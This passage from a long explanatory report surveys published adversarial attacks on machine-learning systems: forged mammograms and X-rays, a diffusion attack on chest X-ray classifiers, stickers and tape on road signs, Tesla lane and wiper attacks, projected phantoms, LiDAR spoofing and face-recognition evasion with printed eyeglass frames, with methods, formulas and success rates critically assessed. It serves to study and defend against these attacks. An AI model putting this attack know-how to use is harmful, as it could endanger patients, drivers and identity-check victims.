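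The network test was a field test in a working hospital, while the reader test was a laboratory demonstration with public scans. Mirsky and colleagues did not send a forged scan to a radiologist on duty, so nobody knows whether the hospital's routine would have caught one. The network findings come from one hospital in or before 2019, although the supplier's answer suggests that the hospital was not unusual.

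### Forged mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) forged breast X-rays in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Their generators took in a whole mammogram and returned an altered version, rather than filling a small cube. One generator inserted cancerous tissue into images of healthy breasts, and the other removed it from images with cancer.

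The researchers also trained a diagnostic model and tested it on 438 unseen images. It classified 363 of them correctly. After those images were forged, its classification changed for 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer changed the classification in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), while inserting it did so in 209 of 319 (65.5%).

However, the model was weak. Its AUROC on real images was 0.82, and it caught only 44 of the 74 cancers in the test set. A model that misses 30 real cancers already tends to answer "no cancer", so small changes to the images may be enough to make it miss the other 44. The 95.5% result is therefore weaker evidence about products that find most cancers. On the forged images, the AUROC was 0.94 when the researchers counted the forged finding as the correct answer, which equals 0.06 against the true diagnosis. The model thus separated forged cancers from forged healthy breasts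 better than it separated real cancers from real healthy breasts, perhaps because the generators produced more typical examples of each.

The images were also smaller than those in a clinic. GANs become unstable at high resolution, so Zhou and colleagues reduced mammograms of up to 4096 × 3328 pixels to 1728 × 1408, leaving between 18% and 29% of the pixels. Small calcium deposits, which were the sign of cancer in 27% of the patients with the disease, are among the details most degraded by this reduction. Traces of forgery might have been easier to see at full size, but the generators could not produce images that large.

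Five radiologists who specialise in breast imaging then labelled each image as real, fake or impossible to tell, without making a diagnosis. In the main session they looked at 436 images, half of them forged. Next they studied 100 pairs of real and forged images, each with a third picture that marked the differences, and repeated the test on 440 new images.

| Years in breast imaging | Fakes caught, before training | Fakes caught, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
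|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The range of 29% to 71% is meaningful only alongside the last two columns. The radiologist with 13 years of experience caught more fakes after the training but by then accepted only half of the real images, which looks more like general suspicion than skill. Averaged over the five readers, the share of fakes caught rose from 46% to 49%, and the share of real images accepted fell from 83% to 78%. These averages show no overall gain, and one reader got clearly worse, though Zhou and colleagues saw promise in the training because two readers caught clearly more fakes. The reader with seven years of experience did well both times, so the forgeries contained visible signs, but looking at 100 examples without explanation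 was apparently a poor way to learn them.

### X-rays made with a general-purpose chatbot

In 2019 a forger had to train a GAN, but by 2025 a consumer product could produce a plausible X-ray from a written request. *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman et al., 2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 images, half real and half generated. One set contained 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, with fakes made by GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The other contained 110 chest X-rays, with fakes made by RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers had built to generate chest X-rays.

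The radiologists first rated the quality of the images in the first set and made diagnoses, without knowing what the study was about. Seven of the 17 (41%) noticed that the set contained generated images, according to the study's abstract and Hall (2026), *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* This figure does not measure how many fakes an unsuspecting radiologist would catch. The press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), states that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", without specifying whether 41% refers to readers or images. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an article on deepfakes aimed at doctors, took it to mean that the radiologists had identified 41% of the synthetic images.

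Each of the ten participants who noticed nothing had looked at 77 fakes. They may have missed them partly because they did not know such fakes existed. Blum (2026) reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of the participants were unaware that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays.

Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they sorted real from fake with an average accuracy of 75% in the first set and 70% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual accuracy in the first set ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better than the rest. GPT-4o itself reached 85% and GPT-5 reached 83%, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 60%. Common signs of a fake were excessive symmetry, uniform noise and bones that looked too smooth.

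According to the urgent-care journal JUCM, the radiologists also diagnosed the generated images about as accurately as the real ones, at about 92% for both. Someone who asks for an image of a fracture therefore gets one that a radiologist will usually read as a fracture. That would be enough for a false insurance claim, which doesn't require breaking into a hospital.

Newer models have since replaced the one that produced these results. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested two later generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, on four radiologists. The radiologists caught 45% of the fakes and correctly accepted 92% of the real images. They caught 56% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, and 34% of those for which the generator also received a real X-ray of a healthy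 person and added the disease to it. The real X-ray already contains believable ribs, heart and noise, so the generator has to create only the disease, much as CT-GAN creates only the centre of a cube.

The 45% and the earlier 75% measure different things. Accuracy counts real and fake images together, and the comparable figure for the four radiologists is 69%, the average of the shares of real and fake images they identified correctly. The two results are therefore closer than they look. They also come from different readers and images, so they do not show that fakes became much harder to detect within a year.

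Researchers also generate fake signs of disease for useful purposes. *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) describes a program that adds lung nodules of a chosen shape and visibility to chest X-rays, to give detection models more training examples. Three radiologists judged 25 real and 25 generated nodules, and accepted 90% of the real ones and 80% of the generated ones as real. The sample is small, but the rates are close enough to suggest that a forger could use such a tool with little further work.

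### A diffusion attack on chest X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment that falls between forgery and perturbation. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to alter X-rays so that a classifier would mislabel them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and a written prompt influences what it restores.

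The attack first compresses the X-ray into a shorter list of numbers, z₀, and mixes in random noise n:

zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · n.

The smaller αₜ is, the more noise the mixture contains. The diffusion model then estimates the noise, and the program subtracts this estimate, n̂, to recover the image:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · n̂) / √αₜ.

If the estimate were perfect, ẑ₀ would equal z₀ and the X-ray would come back almost unchanged. Putting the first formula into the second gives the size of the change:

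ẑ₀ − z₀ = √((1 − αₜ) / αₜ) · (n − n̂).

The image thus changes only through errors in the noise estimate, which depends on the prompt. The prompt is "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word with no fixed meaning. The attacker calculates how the prompt's numerical representation affects the classifier's output and adjusts that representation until the classifier errs. The diffusion model turns this change in the prompt's meaning into image changes that look natural in an X-ray, whereas PGD alters the pixels directly. The calculation requires access to the classifier's internals, so this is a white-box attack.

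The researchers tested three network designs on detecting atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and on recognising many chest diseases at once. The table gives AUROC.

| Task | Network | Clean | PGD | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Many diseases | DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
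| Many diseases | ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Many diseases | EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Pal and colleagues' PGD results cast doubt on their conclusion that their diffusion attack is stronger than PGD. In the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, PGD with full knowledge of the weights reduced the AUROC to 0 on all three tasks, but in Pal and colleagues' test it reduced one network's AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.75. This is probably because they used a weak version of PGD, not because the network was unusually robust. The diffusion attack is still serious, since it reduces the models to about the level of guessing, but a well-executed PGD attack does more damage.

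The attack by Pal and colleagues has the advantage of making changes that resemble normal variation between X-rays. A clinician compared the altered images with the originals and would have kept the same diagnosis for 95.9% of them in the atelectasis task. In these cases the disease is still visible, as it is after a perturbation, and an attentive doctor could correct the model. In the task with many diseases, the share was only 73.8%. In the remaining quarter, the attack had changed the visible finding and unintentionally produced a forgery. These images are poor evidence that the classifier is fragile, because its new answer may be correct for the altered image. The judgement also rests on a single clinician, and Pal and colleagues call for a larger panel.

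### From the reading room to the clinic

Most of these studies asked readers to find fakes in image sets that contained many of them. Half of the mammograms were forged, and 80% of the images in the study by Wang and colleagues were synthetic. Forgeries would be extremely rare in a hospital, so most suspicions would be false. Suppose that ten of 100,000 X-rays are forged and that radiologists perform as those four did. They would catch four or five of the forgeries and wrongly suspect about 7,600 real images. That is about 1,700 false alarms for every forgery caught, more than a hospital could investigate. In practice, radiologists would require stronger evidence before suspecting an image, and would catch fewer forgeries.

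In clinical work, radiologists also have the patient's earlier scans and notes, which the tests left out. Zhou and colleagues argue that a radiologist would quickly notice if someone had replaced a whole image, because it would not match these records. This is plausible for a fabricated X-ray of a stranger's chest, but less clear for a forgery that leaves the patient's own anatomy in place. If someone erases a tumour that last year's scan showed, the earlier scan contradicts the new one. If someone adds a tumour, an earlier clean scan does not contradict it, because the tumour could have grown since then. If someone erases a tumour from a patient's first scan, there is no earlier scan to compare it with.

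The second part of the study by Wang and colleagues provides the closest evidence on comparison. For fakes built on a real X-ray, they showed each radiologist the ones that radiologist had missed, each beside a genuine X-ray from a different patient with the same disease. Radiologists correctly identified the fake 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that a reference image helps in spotting artificial texture, but not how well a radiologist would do with the same patient's earlier scan.

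Later care would uncover some forgeries. A biopsy of an injected tumour finds healthy tissue, and a new scan shows clean lungs unless the attacker alters that one as well. Mirsky and colleagues note that a forger could make a false nodule grow from one scan to the next. Before the forgery is discovered, the patient may have had an unnecessary operation or months of fear. Doctors have no routine reason to re-examine a scan that appears healthy, so an erased tumour may stay hidden until symptoms appear.

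Some features of the tests made detection easier than it would be in clinical practice. The warned readers knew that fakes were present, and even the unsuspecting radiologists in the 2026 study had to rate image quality and later answer whether anything had seemed unusual. Other features made detection harder, such as the reduced mammograms and the cropped JPEG copies that Wang and colleagues used in place of original DICOM files. The size of either effect is unknown. A direct test would place a few forgeries in a hospital's normal workload, with earlier scans and notes available and safeguards for patients. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that a radiologist who sees only the image cannot reliably tell whether it is genuine. Wang and colleagues therefore want hospitals to verify where an image came from, for example with digital signatures, instead of relying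 on radiologists to spot fakes.

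## Attacks on the cameras and sensors of road vehicles

Roadside attackers use paper, tape, light and lasers to change what a car's camera records, but they have little control over how the result will look to the camera. Digital signatures, which can prove that nobody has altered a medical scan since it left the scanner, do not protect a car from a doctored street sign, because the attacker changes the sign before any image file exists.

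A car's camera records each object many times, at about 20 images, or frames, a second, and software combines the readings before the car brakes, steers or changes speed. A misread frame, meaning a wrong output for one image, does not necessarily change a driving decision, but many experiments have measured only misread frames.

### Optimising over many views

As a car approaches a sign, the sign's size, angle and lighting change in the camera image. The perturbations that mislead diagnostic models depend on exact pixel values, nearly all of which change under these conditions. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists other obstacles. A camera may not register a very faint change, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker can alter the sign but not the background, which looks different from every position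 on the road.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem with a method called expectation over transformation. It optimises the average result over many simulated views instead of the result for one picture. The attacker looks for the altered object x̂ that maximises

E[ log P(y* | t(x̂)) − λ · d(t(x̂), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T.

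x is the original object or picture, x̂ is the altered version, and t is one transformation, such as turning it by 20 degrees, darkening it slightly and adding camera noise. T is the range of transformations the attacker expects, and E is the average over that range. P(y* | t(x̂)) is the probability the model assigns to y*, the wrong label chosen by the attacker, after transformation t. The distance d measures how different x̂ looks from x under the same transformation, and λ sets the weight given to this difference.

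At every step, the program draws a new batch of views, calculates how each point of the surface affects the model's output in those views, and adjusts the surface accordingly. This also works for solid objects, because in a simple simulation each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of points on the object's painted surface, so the program can trace the gradient from the picture back to the paint.

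The logarithm makes the method favour patterns that work in every view. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 99% in three views and 1% in a fourth, while pattern B gives it 60% in all four. A has the higher average probability, at 74.5%. But the average of the natural logarithms is −1.16 for A and −0.51 for B, so the method ranks B higher. An attacker who wants to fool a moving car usually needs a pattern like B.

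Athalye and colleagues first tested 1,000 altered photographs in simulation, applying 1,000 random transformations to each. InceptionV3, an image classifier whose weights they had, gave the altered photographs the wrong label they had chosen 96.4% of the time on average. It gave the unaltered photographs that label only 0.01% of the time, so the attack caused nearly all of these errors. The classifier labeled the unaltered photographs correctly only 70% of the time under the same transformations, so counting any error as a success would have inflated the attack's success rate.

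Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with an altered shell pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. The attack was less successful with a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in ten. It made no errors on unaltered prints of either object. This white-box laboratory demonstration tested single photographs and involved no vehicle or driving decision.

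A perturbation generally has to be larger to work from a wider range of views. Adversarial patches are designed without any attempt to hide them, which allows the perturbation to be large. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised a patch over random positions, sizes and rotations so that an attacker could print it and place it beside an object without knowing exactly where the camera would be.

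### The altered stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to road signs and added the limits of printing and placement. Their method looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(x + A(M · δ)), y*) ].

M is a mask with ones where the attacker may put a sticker and zeros elsewhere. It keeps the perturbation on the sign and can give it the shape of graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. NPS, the non-printability score, is zero if a printer can reproduce every colour in the pattern and grows as the colours get further from printable ones. J is the loss, which is small when the classifier f gives the wrong label y*. A moves and turns the stickers to match the sign in each image x. The images include real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles, because simulated views may miss some physical effects.

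The researchers trained two sign classifiers, one mainly on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. In the stationary test, they photographed a stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances from 1.5 to 12 metres. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had correctly classified the unaltered sign from the same position. Black and white stickers made the American classifier output "speed limit 45" in all 15 images, and stickers shaped like graffiti did so in 10. The margin between the two labels' scores was sometimes narrow. From 1.5 metres at 45 degrees, "speed limit 45" scored 0.37 and "stop" scored 0.31.

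For the driving test, they recorded video from a car approaching the sign at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth frame. With the black and white stickers on the sign, the American classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 84.8% of these frames and the German one in 87.5%.

The attack was easier because the researchers had the weights of both classifiers and cropped each frame by hand so that the sign filled it. With more random cropping, one classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 70% of cases and the other in 60%. A car must find signs in the whole frame, so it needs a model called a detector. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted the method to detectors.

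The classifier did not control a car, so this test measured only misread frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, so an attack that works in 85% of them would usually succeed. It was unclear in 2017 whether production cars did this.

### Stickers, tape and projectors on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs, designed without access to the target model, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. The paper does not establish that this changed how the car drove.

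*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its central result is a changed driving decision. The lab first tried to hide a lane marking from the car's lane recognition. This worked in edited images and on a real road, but only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The lab concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack.

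They then did the reverse and made the car detect a lane that did not exist. Adding three tiny squares to a camera image was enough. In the road test, they put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, in line with the marking on the car's right. With Autosteer on, the car followed the stickers across the intersection, mistook the left edge of its proper lane for the right edge of its path, and steered into the oncoming lane.

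The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the model on many broken and partly covered lane markings. That would explain why it was hard to hide a lane from the model, and perhaps also why it took so little to make the model detect a lane that wasn't there. The report doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

The same lab attacked Tesla's automatic wipers, which used a camera and a neural network instead of a rain sensor. Each query to the car took at least a second, too slow for methods that estimate gradients from large numbers of queries, so the researchers started with 50 random noise images and moved them step by step towards the best ones found so far. In one example, the model's rain score rose from 0.01 to 0.82, although the altered image looked almost the same as the original. For the physical test, they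 displayed a pattern on a television in view of the camera, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen.

Tesla replied that the television test "is not a real-world situation that drivers would face", according to Electrek. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* reports that the company also called the adversarial attack unrealistic. The objection is stronger for the television than for the stickers, which are cheap and can stay on a road unattended. Autopilot requires supervision, and an attentive driver could still have corrected the steering.

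In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The cameras of two Teslas from 2016 read the limit as 85. When the driver switched on a cruise control that took its target speed from the sign, the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked. A newer camera from the same supplier, Mobileye, did not make the mistake. Mobileye objected that the altered sign could mislead a person too. That is plausible, but a person would be less likely to believe an 85 mph limit on a road built for 35.

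Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, attacked driver-assistance systems with light instead of stickers. They projected the image of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, which made the Tesla stop in the road. The Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but does not control the car, gave false notifications in response to projected signs.

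The projected pedestrian is more like a forged tumour than an adversarial perturbation, because the image does show a person. The system failed because it treated a flat picture as a solid obstacle. The attacker leaves nothing at the scene, though a driver may see the projection.

### Thirty attacks on four production cars

Each of these tests involved very few car models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared how published attacks performed on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose the three sticker methods that had already transferred between machine-learning models in the physical world, all designed to hide a sign from the detector. The methods were SIB (2019), FTE (2022) and RP2, the detector version of the method by Eykholt and colleagues.

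None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. It computed each pattern on two substitute detectors, then drove each car past the altered signs three times per pattern on the roof of a parking structure. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read a 25 mph sign. All of them read every unaltered sign correctly. The table gives the number of successful runs across both substitute detectors.

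| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations of method, substitute, car and sign worked, and each worked in all three runs. RP2 succeeded with Faster R-CNN as the substitute, and SIB succeeded with YOLO v5. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it fooled none of the four cars.

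Three runs per combination are too few to give a precise success rate. A combination that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The broad pattern is more reliable than the result for any single combination, because 28 combinations failed in every run. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only four models.

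The study counted an attack as successful if the sign did not appear on the car's display when the driver needed it. This meant that the whole recognition system had failed, rather than misreading a single frame. Success did not require a change in the car's driving decisions, and the team did not test whether any car would have driven through the stop sign.

### Cars that remember signs

While looking for a reason for the failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars still reacted to a sign after it had been removed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds, but these systems kept the sign in memory until the car had passed where the sign had been.

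This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates in those stretches. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed in every stretch. To invent one, it has to succeed only once:

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

inventing = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

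If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Averaging the success rate over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied this to outdoor measurements of each attack's success rate, recorded in five-metre bands. They averaged the results over several speeds and memorisation times of up to one second. The table covers attempts to hide a stop sign from research models.

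| Method | White-box, average over distance | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over distance | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack such as RP2 can fail because it works poorly over one range of distances. In the white-box test, RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At 30 mph, the formula puts RP2's chance of success at 15% if the car needs a full second to memorise a sign, and 2% if the car needs half a second.

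The method behind SIB made models detect a nonexistent stop sign with a success rate of 87.6% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and 64.2% when the attack was transferred from another model. Both rates account for the system's memory of signs it has already detected. This is consistent with Tencent's experience that creating a false lane was easier than hiding a real one, although lane detection works differently. Memory would also help an attacker who briefly flashes a phantom sign, because the car may keep the sign in memory after the light has gone.

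Memory cannot explain all the differences between the cars. Car 1 was the only one that did not remember signs, yet it resisted every attack, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. The unknown models inside the cars probably matter as much. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but one sticker in steady light is likely to succeed or fail in several neighbouring stretches together, which would make hiding a sign easier than calculated.

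The driving speed may also have affected the result. For safety, the cars moved at only 5 mph and started about 50 metres from the sign, so they had up to 22 seconds to read it. At 30 mph they would have had less than four seconds. A car that remembers signs gets far more chances to recognise one at the lower speed, so some attacks that failed on the roof might succeed on a road.

The calculation does not cover attacks that cause one sign to be misread as another, as the original stickers of Eykholt and colleagues did. The outcome of such an attack depends on whether the car lets a later reading replace an earlier one, which Wang and colleagues left for future work.

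### False and missing objects in LiDAR

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR, a sensor that emits laser pulses and measures how long their reflections take to return. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. The sensor repeats this in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surroundings.

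In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker aims a laser at the sensor. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 15 metres away, whatever is there. An injection attack adds enough false points to resemble a car or pedestrian. A removal attack overwrites real reflections so that an object disappears from the sensor's data. As with a forged scan, the false information enters before any model processes it.

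Early experiments relied heavily on one older sensor, the VLP-16, which scans in a predictable order. An attacker who knows where the sensor is pointing at each moment can place false points precisely. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, and some use pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor accepts a reflection only if the interval between its pulses matches the interval between the pulses sent.

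These features stop some attacks but not others. The researcher Takami Sato explains in Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, a report on a 2024 study, that attackers can inject an object of a chosen shape only into first-generation sensors. His team still hid five real cars from a newer sensor by firing pulses so often that they did not need to know where it was pointing. Pulse fingerprinting considerably weakened even this attack.

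*SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes what the strongest laser attacks could do at that time. Injection could corrupt 99% of the points within an angle of 83 degrees, about 7,000 points, and removal could erase almost everything within 80 degrees. The paper's own target is the software that works out where the vehicle is by comparing a scan with earlier scans or a map. An error there can put the car in the wrong place even if every object is detected correctly.

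Until recently, researchers had attacked LiDAR from at most 15 metres away, and mostly on stationary vehicles. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that tracks a car from 110 metres away and keeps a laser on its sensor at 60 km/h. They also bypassed pulse fingerprinting, a defence that checks the interval between laser pulses. An attacker with some knowledge of the scan's timing can fire only while the sensor scans the target area, and so rapidly that some pulses match the expected interval by chance. On three commercial sensors, this removed more than 96% of the points within the attacked area.

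In the driving tests, the older removal method worked at least 96% of the time at 60 km/h until the car was 20 metres from the object, which the researchers give as the car's braking distance. The method for newer sensors, which have fingerprinting, worked every time until the car was 40 metres away. If the hidden object reappears at that point, the car still has twice the distance it needs to brake, so the 100% success rate is less alarming than it seems.

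These high-speed figures describe objects missing from the sensor's data. The team also tested the effect on driving, using a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source self-driving program. The vehicle failed to detect a mock car ahead and hit it. This is direct evidence that the attack changed a driving decision, but the conditions were mild. The removal test took place at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, according to Sato and colleagues' project website. The vehicle carried a VLP-32c, which the paper does not name among the sensors with fingerprinting. No published test has yet combined the high speed, the newer sensor and the collision on a commercial robotaxi, which would also have cameras and other sensors to check the LiDAR against.

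*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an attack that uses electromagnetic interference instead of lasers. The interference disturbs the sensor's electronics and does not require precise aim. In tests on five commercial sensors, it could hide an object from 5 metres away and switch off two of the sensors entirely. It also injected more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16, while laser attacks injected fewer than 3,000 at the same rotation speed. A sensor that spins faster records fewer points per turn, so counts from different studies are hard to compare without the rotation speed. The experiments measured effects on sensors and detection models, but not on driving.

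### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling driverless taxis in ordinary traffic by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They were protesting against plans to let the operators, Cruise and Waymo, expand their services. A car with a cone on its bonnet stopped, switched on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone.

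The protest changed a driving decision, but there is no evidence that the software misread a camera image. A cone really was in front of the windscreen, and stopping was a reasonable response whether the software treated it as an obstacle or as something blocking a sensor. A better detector would only have recognised the cone more reliably.

The protest still counts as an attack on the system's availability if the cone stopped the car through its sensors, since the activists meant to stall the vehicle. It is not an adversarial example, because no model had to give a wrong output. The activists used no machine learning, and the same method would work on a car that followed only hand-written rules.

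Unlike the tests on production cars, placing cones on the cars was done without the operators' agreement and was intended to disrupt their service. Waymo called it vandalism. It fits Raff and colleagues' definition of a real-world attack better than any of the sticker or laser experiments do, though it gives little evidence of whether anyone would go to the trouble of making an adversarial patch. It exploited the lack of a driver, who could have got out and taken the cone off the bonnet.

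## Attacks on face recognition and identity checks

When a bank opens accounts through a phone app, no clerk checks the customer's identity in person. The app asks the customer to photograph an identity card and then record a selfie or a short video. The bank's software has to establish that the face matches the card and that the person is really in front of the camera. The best-known laboratory study attacks the face match, while the documented frauds attack the check that the person is present.

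### How a face check works

The software finds the face in the image and rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then turns it into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. In training, the network has learned to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The software compares the new vector with a stored one, for example from the identity card, and accepts the match if

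‖v(a) − v(b)‖ ≤ τ.

Here v(a) and v(b) are the vectors of the two images, the bars stand for the distance between them, and τ is the threshold. Suppose two pictures of the same woman are 0.7 apart, and her picture and a stranger's are 1.3 apart. A threshold of 1.0 accepts her and rejects the stranger. Lowering it to 0.6 would reject more strangers but also reject the woman. Comparing a face with one claimed identity is called verification. In identification, the software searches many stored faces for the best match, as a surveillance system does with a watch list.

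A good photograph produces nearly the same vector as the face, so a match does not prove that anyone is present. A liveness check therefore looks for signs of a real person, often by asking the user to blink, turn the head or repeat a phrase. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "cross-side verification" for a common design in which the phone records the face and a server checks it. The server then depends on pictures from a device that the attacker may own.

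| Attack | What the software receives | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | A real camera's picture of a photograph, screen or mask | The liveness check |
| Camera-feed injection | Prepared or altered video instead of the camera's signal | Trust in the camera, and the liveness check |
| Optimised accessory | A real camera's picture of a live person wearing a printed pattern | The matching |

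An offender can use a deepfake, a synthetic face or voice made with machine learning, in either of the first two attacks, by playing it on a screen in front of a camera or feeding it directly into the software. A filmed screen may show glare or a visible pixel grid, but injected video lacks these traces because no camera filmed a screen. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), the researcher Stephanie Schuckers and the laboratory head Chris Allgrove therefore treat detecting the two attacks as separate tasks. Allgrove said an attacker can insert false video into the camera feed, the app or device, or the connection between the app and the remote server.

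Asking a person to blink or turn their head gives little protection against altered video. According to Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof*, these checks work only if the camera is filming a real person at that moment. Live face-swapping software copies the offender's movements onto the victim's face, so the false face blinks when the offender does.

### The printed eyeglass frames

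In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked the matching step with a pattern printed on eyeglass frames. They first altered whole faces digitally, and the network misidentified every picture after an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would have obscured such a small change. They therefore confined the pattern to the frames, about 6.5% of the picture, where it could be much stronger.

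The program optimised each pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer and restricted it to printable colours, as the later work on stop signs did. It also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may not capture them. Computing a pattern took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing it cost about 22 cents.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143, including the three wearers. Their attempts to avoid recognition, which the paper calls dodging, succeeded in 80% to 100% of the photographs. Their success at impersonating a randomly chosen person varied much more.

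| Network | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | White man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | South Asian woman, 24 | Male colleague, 24 | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | White man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | South Asian woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
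| 143 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

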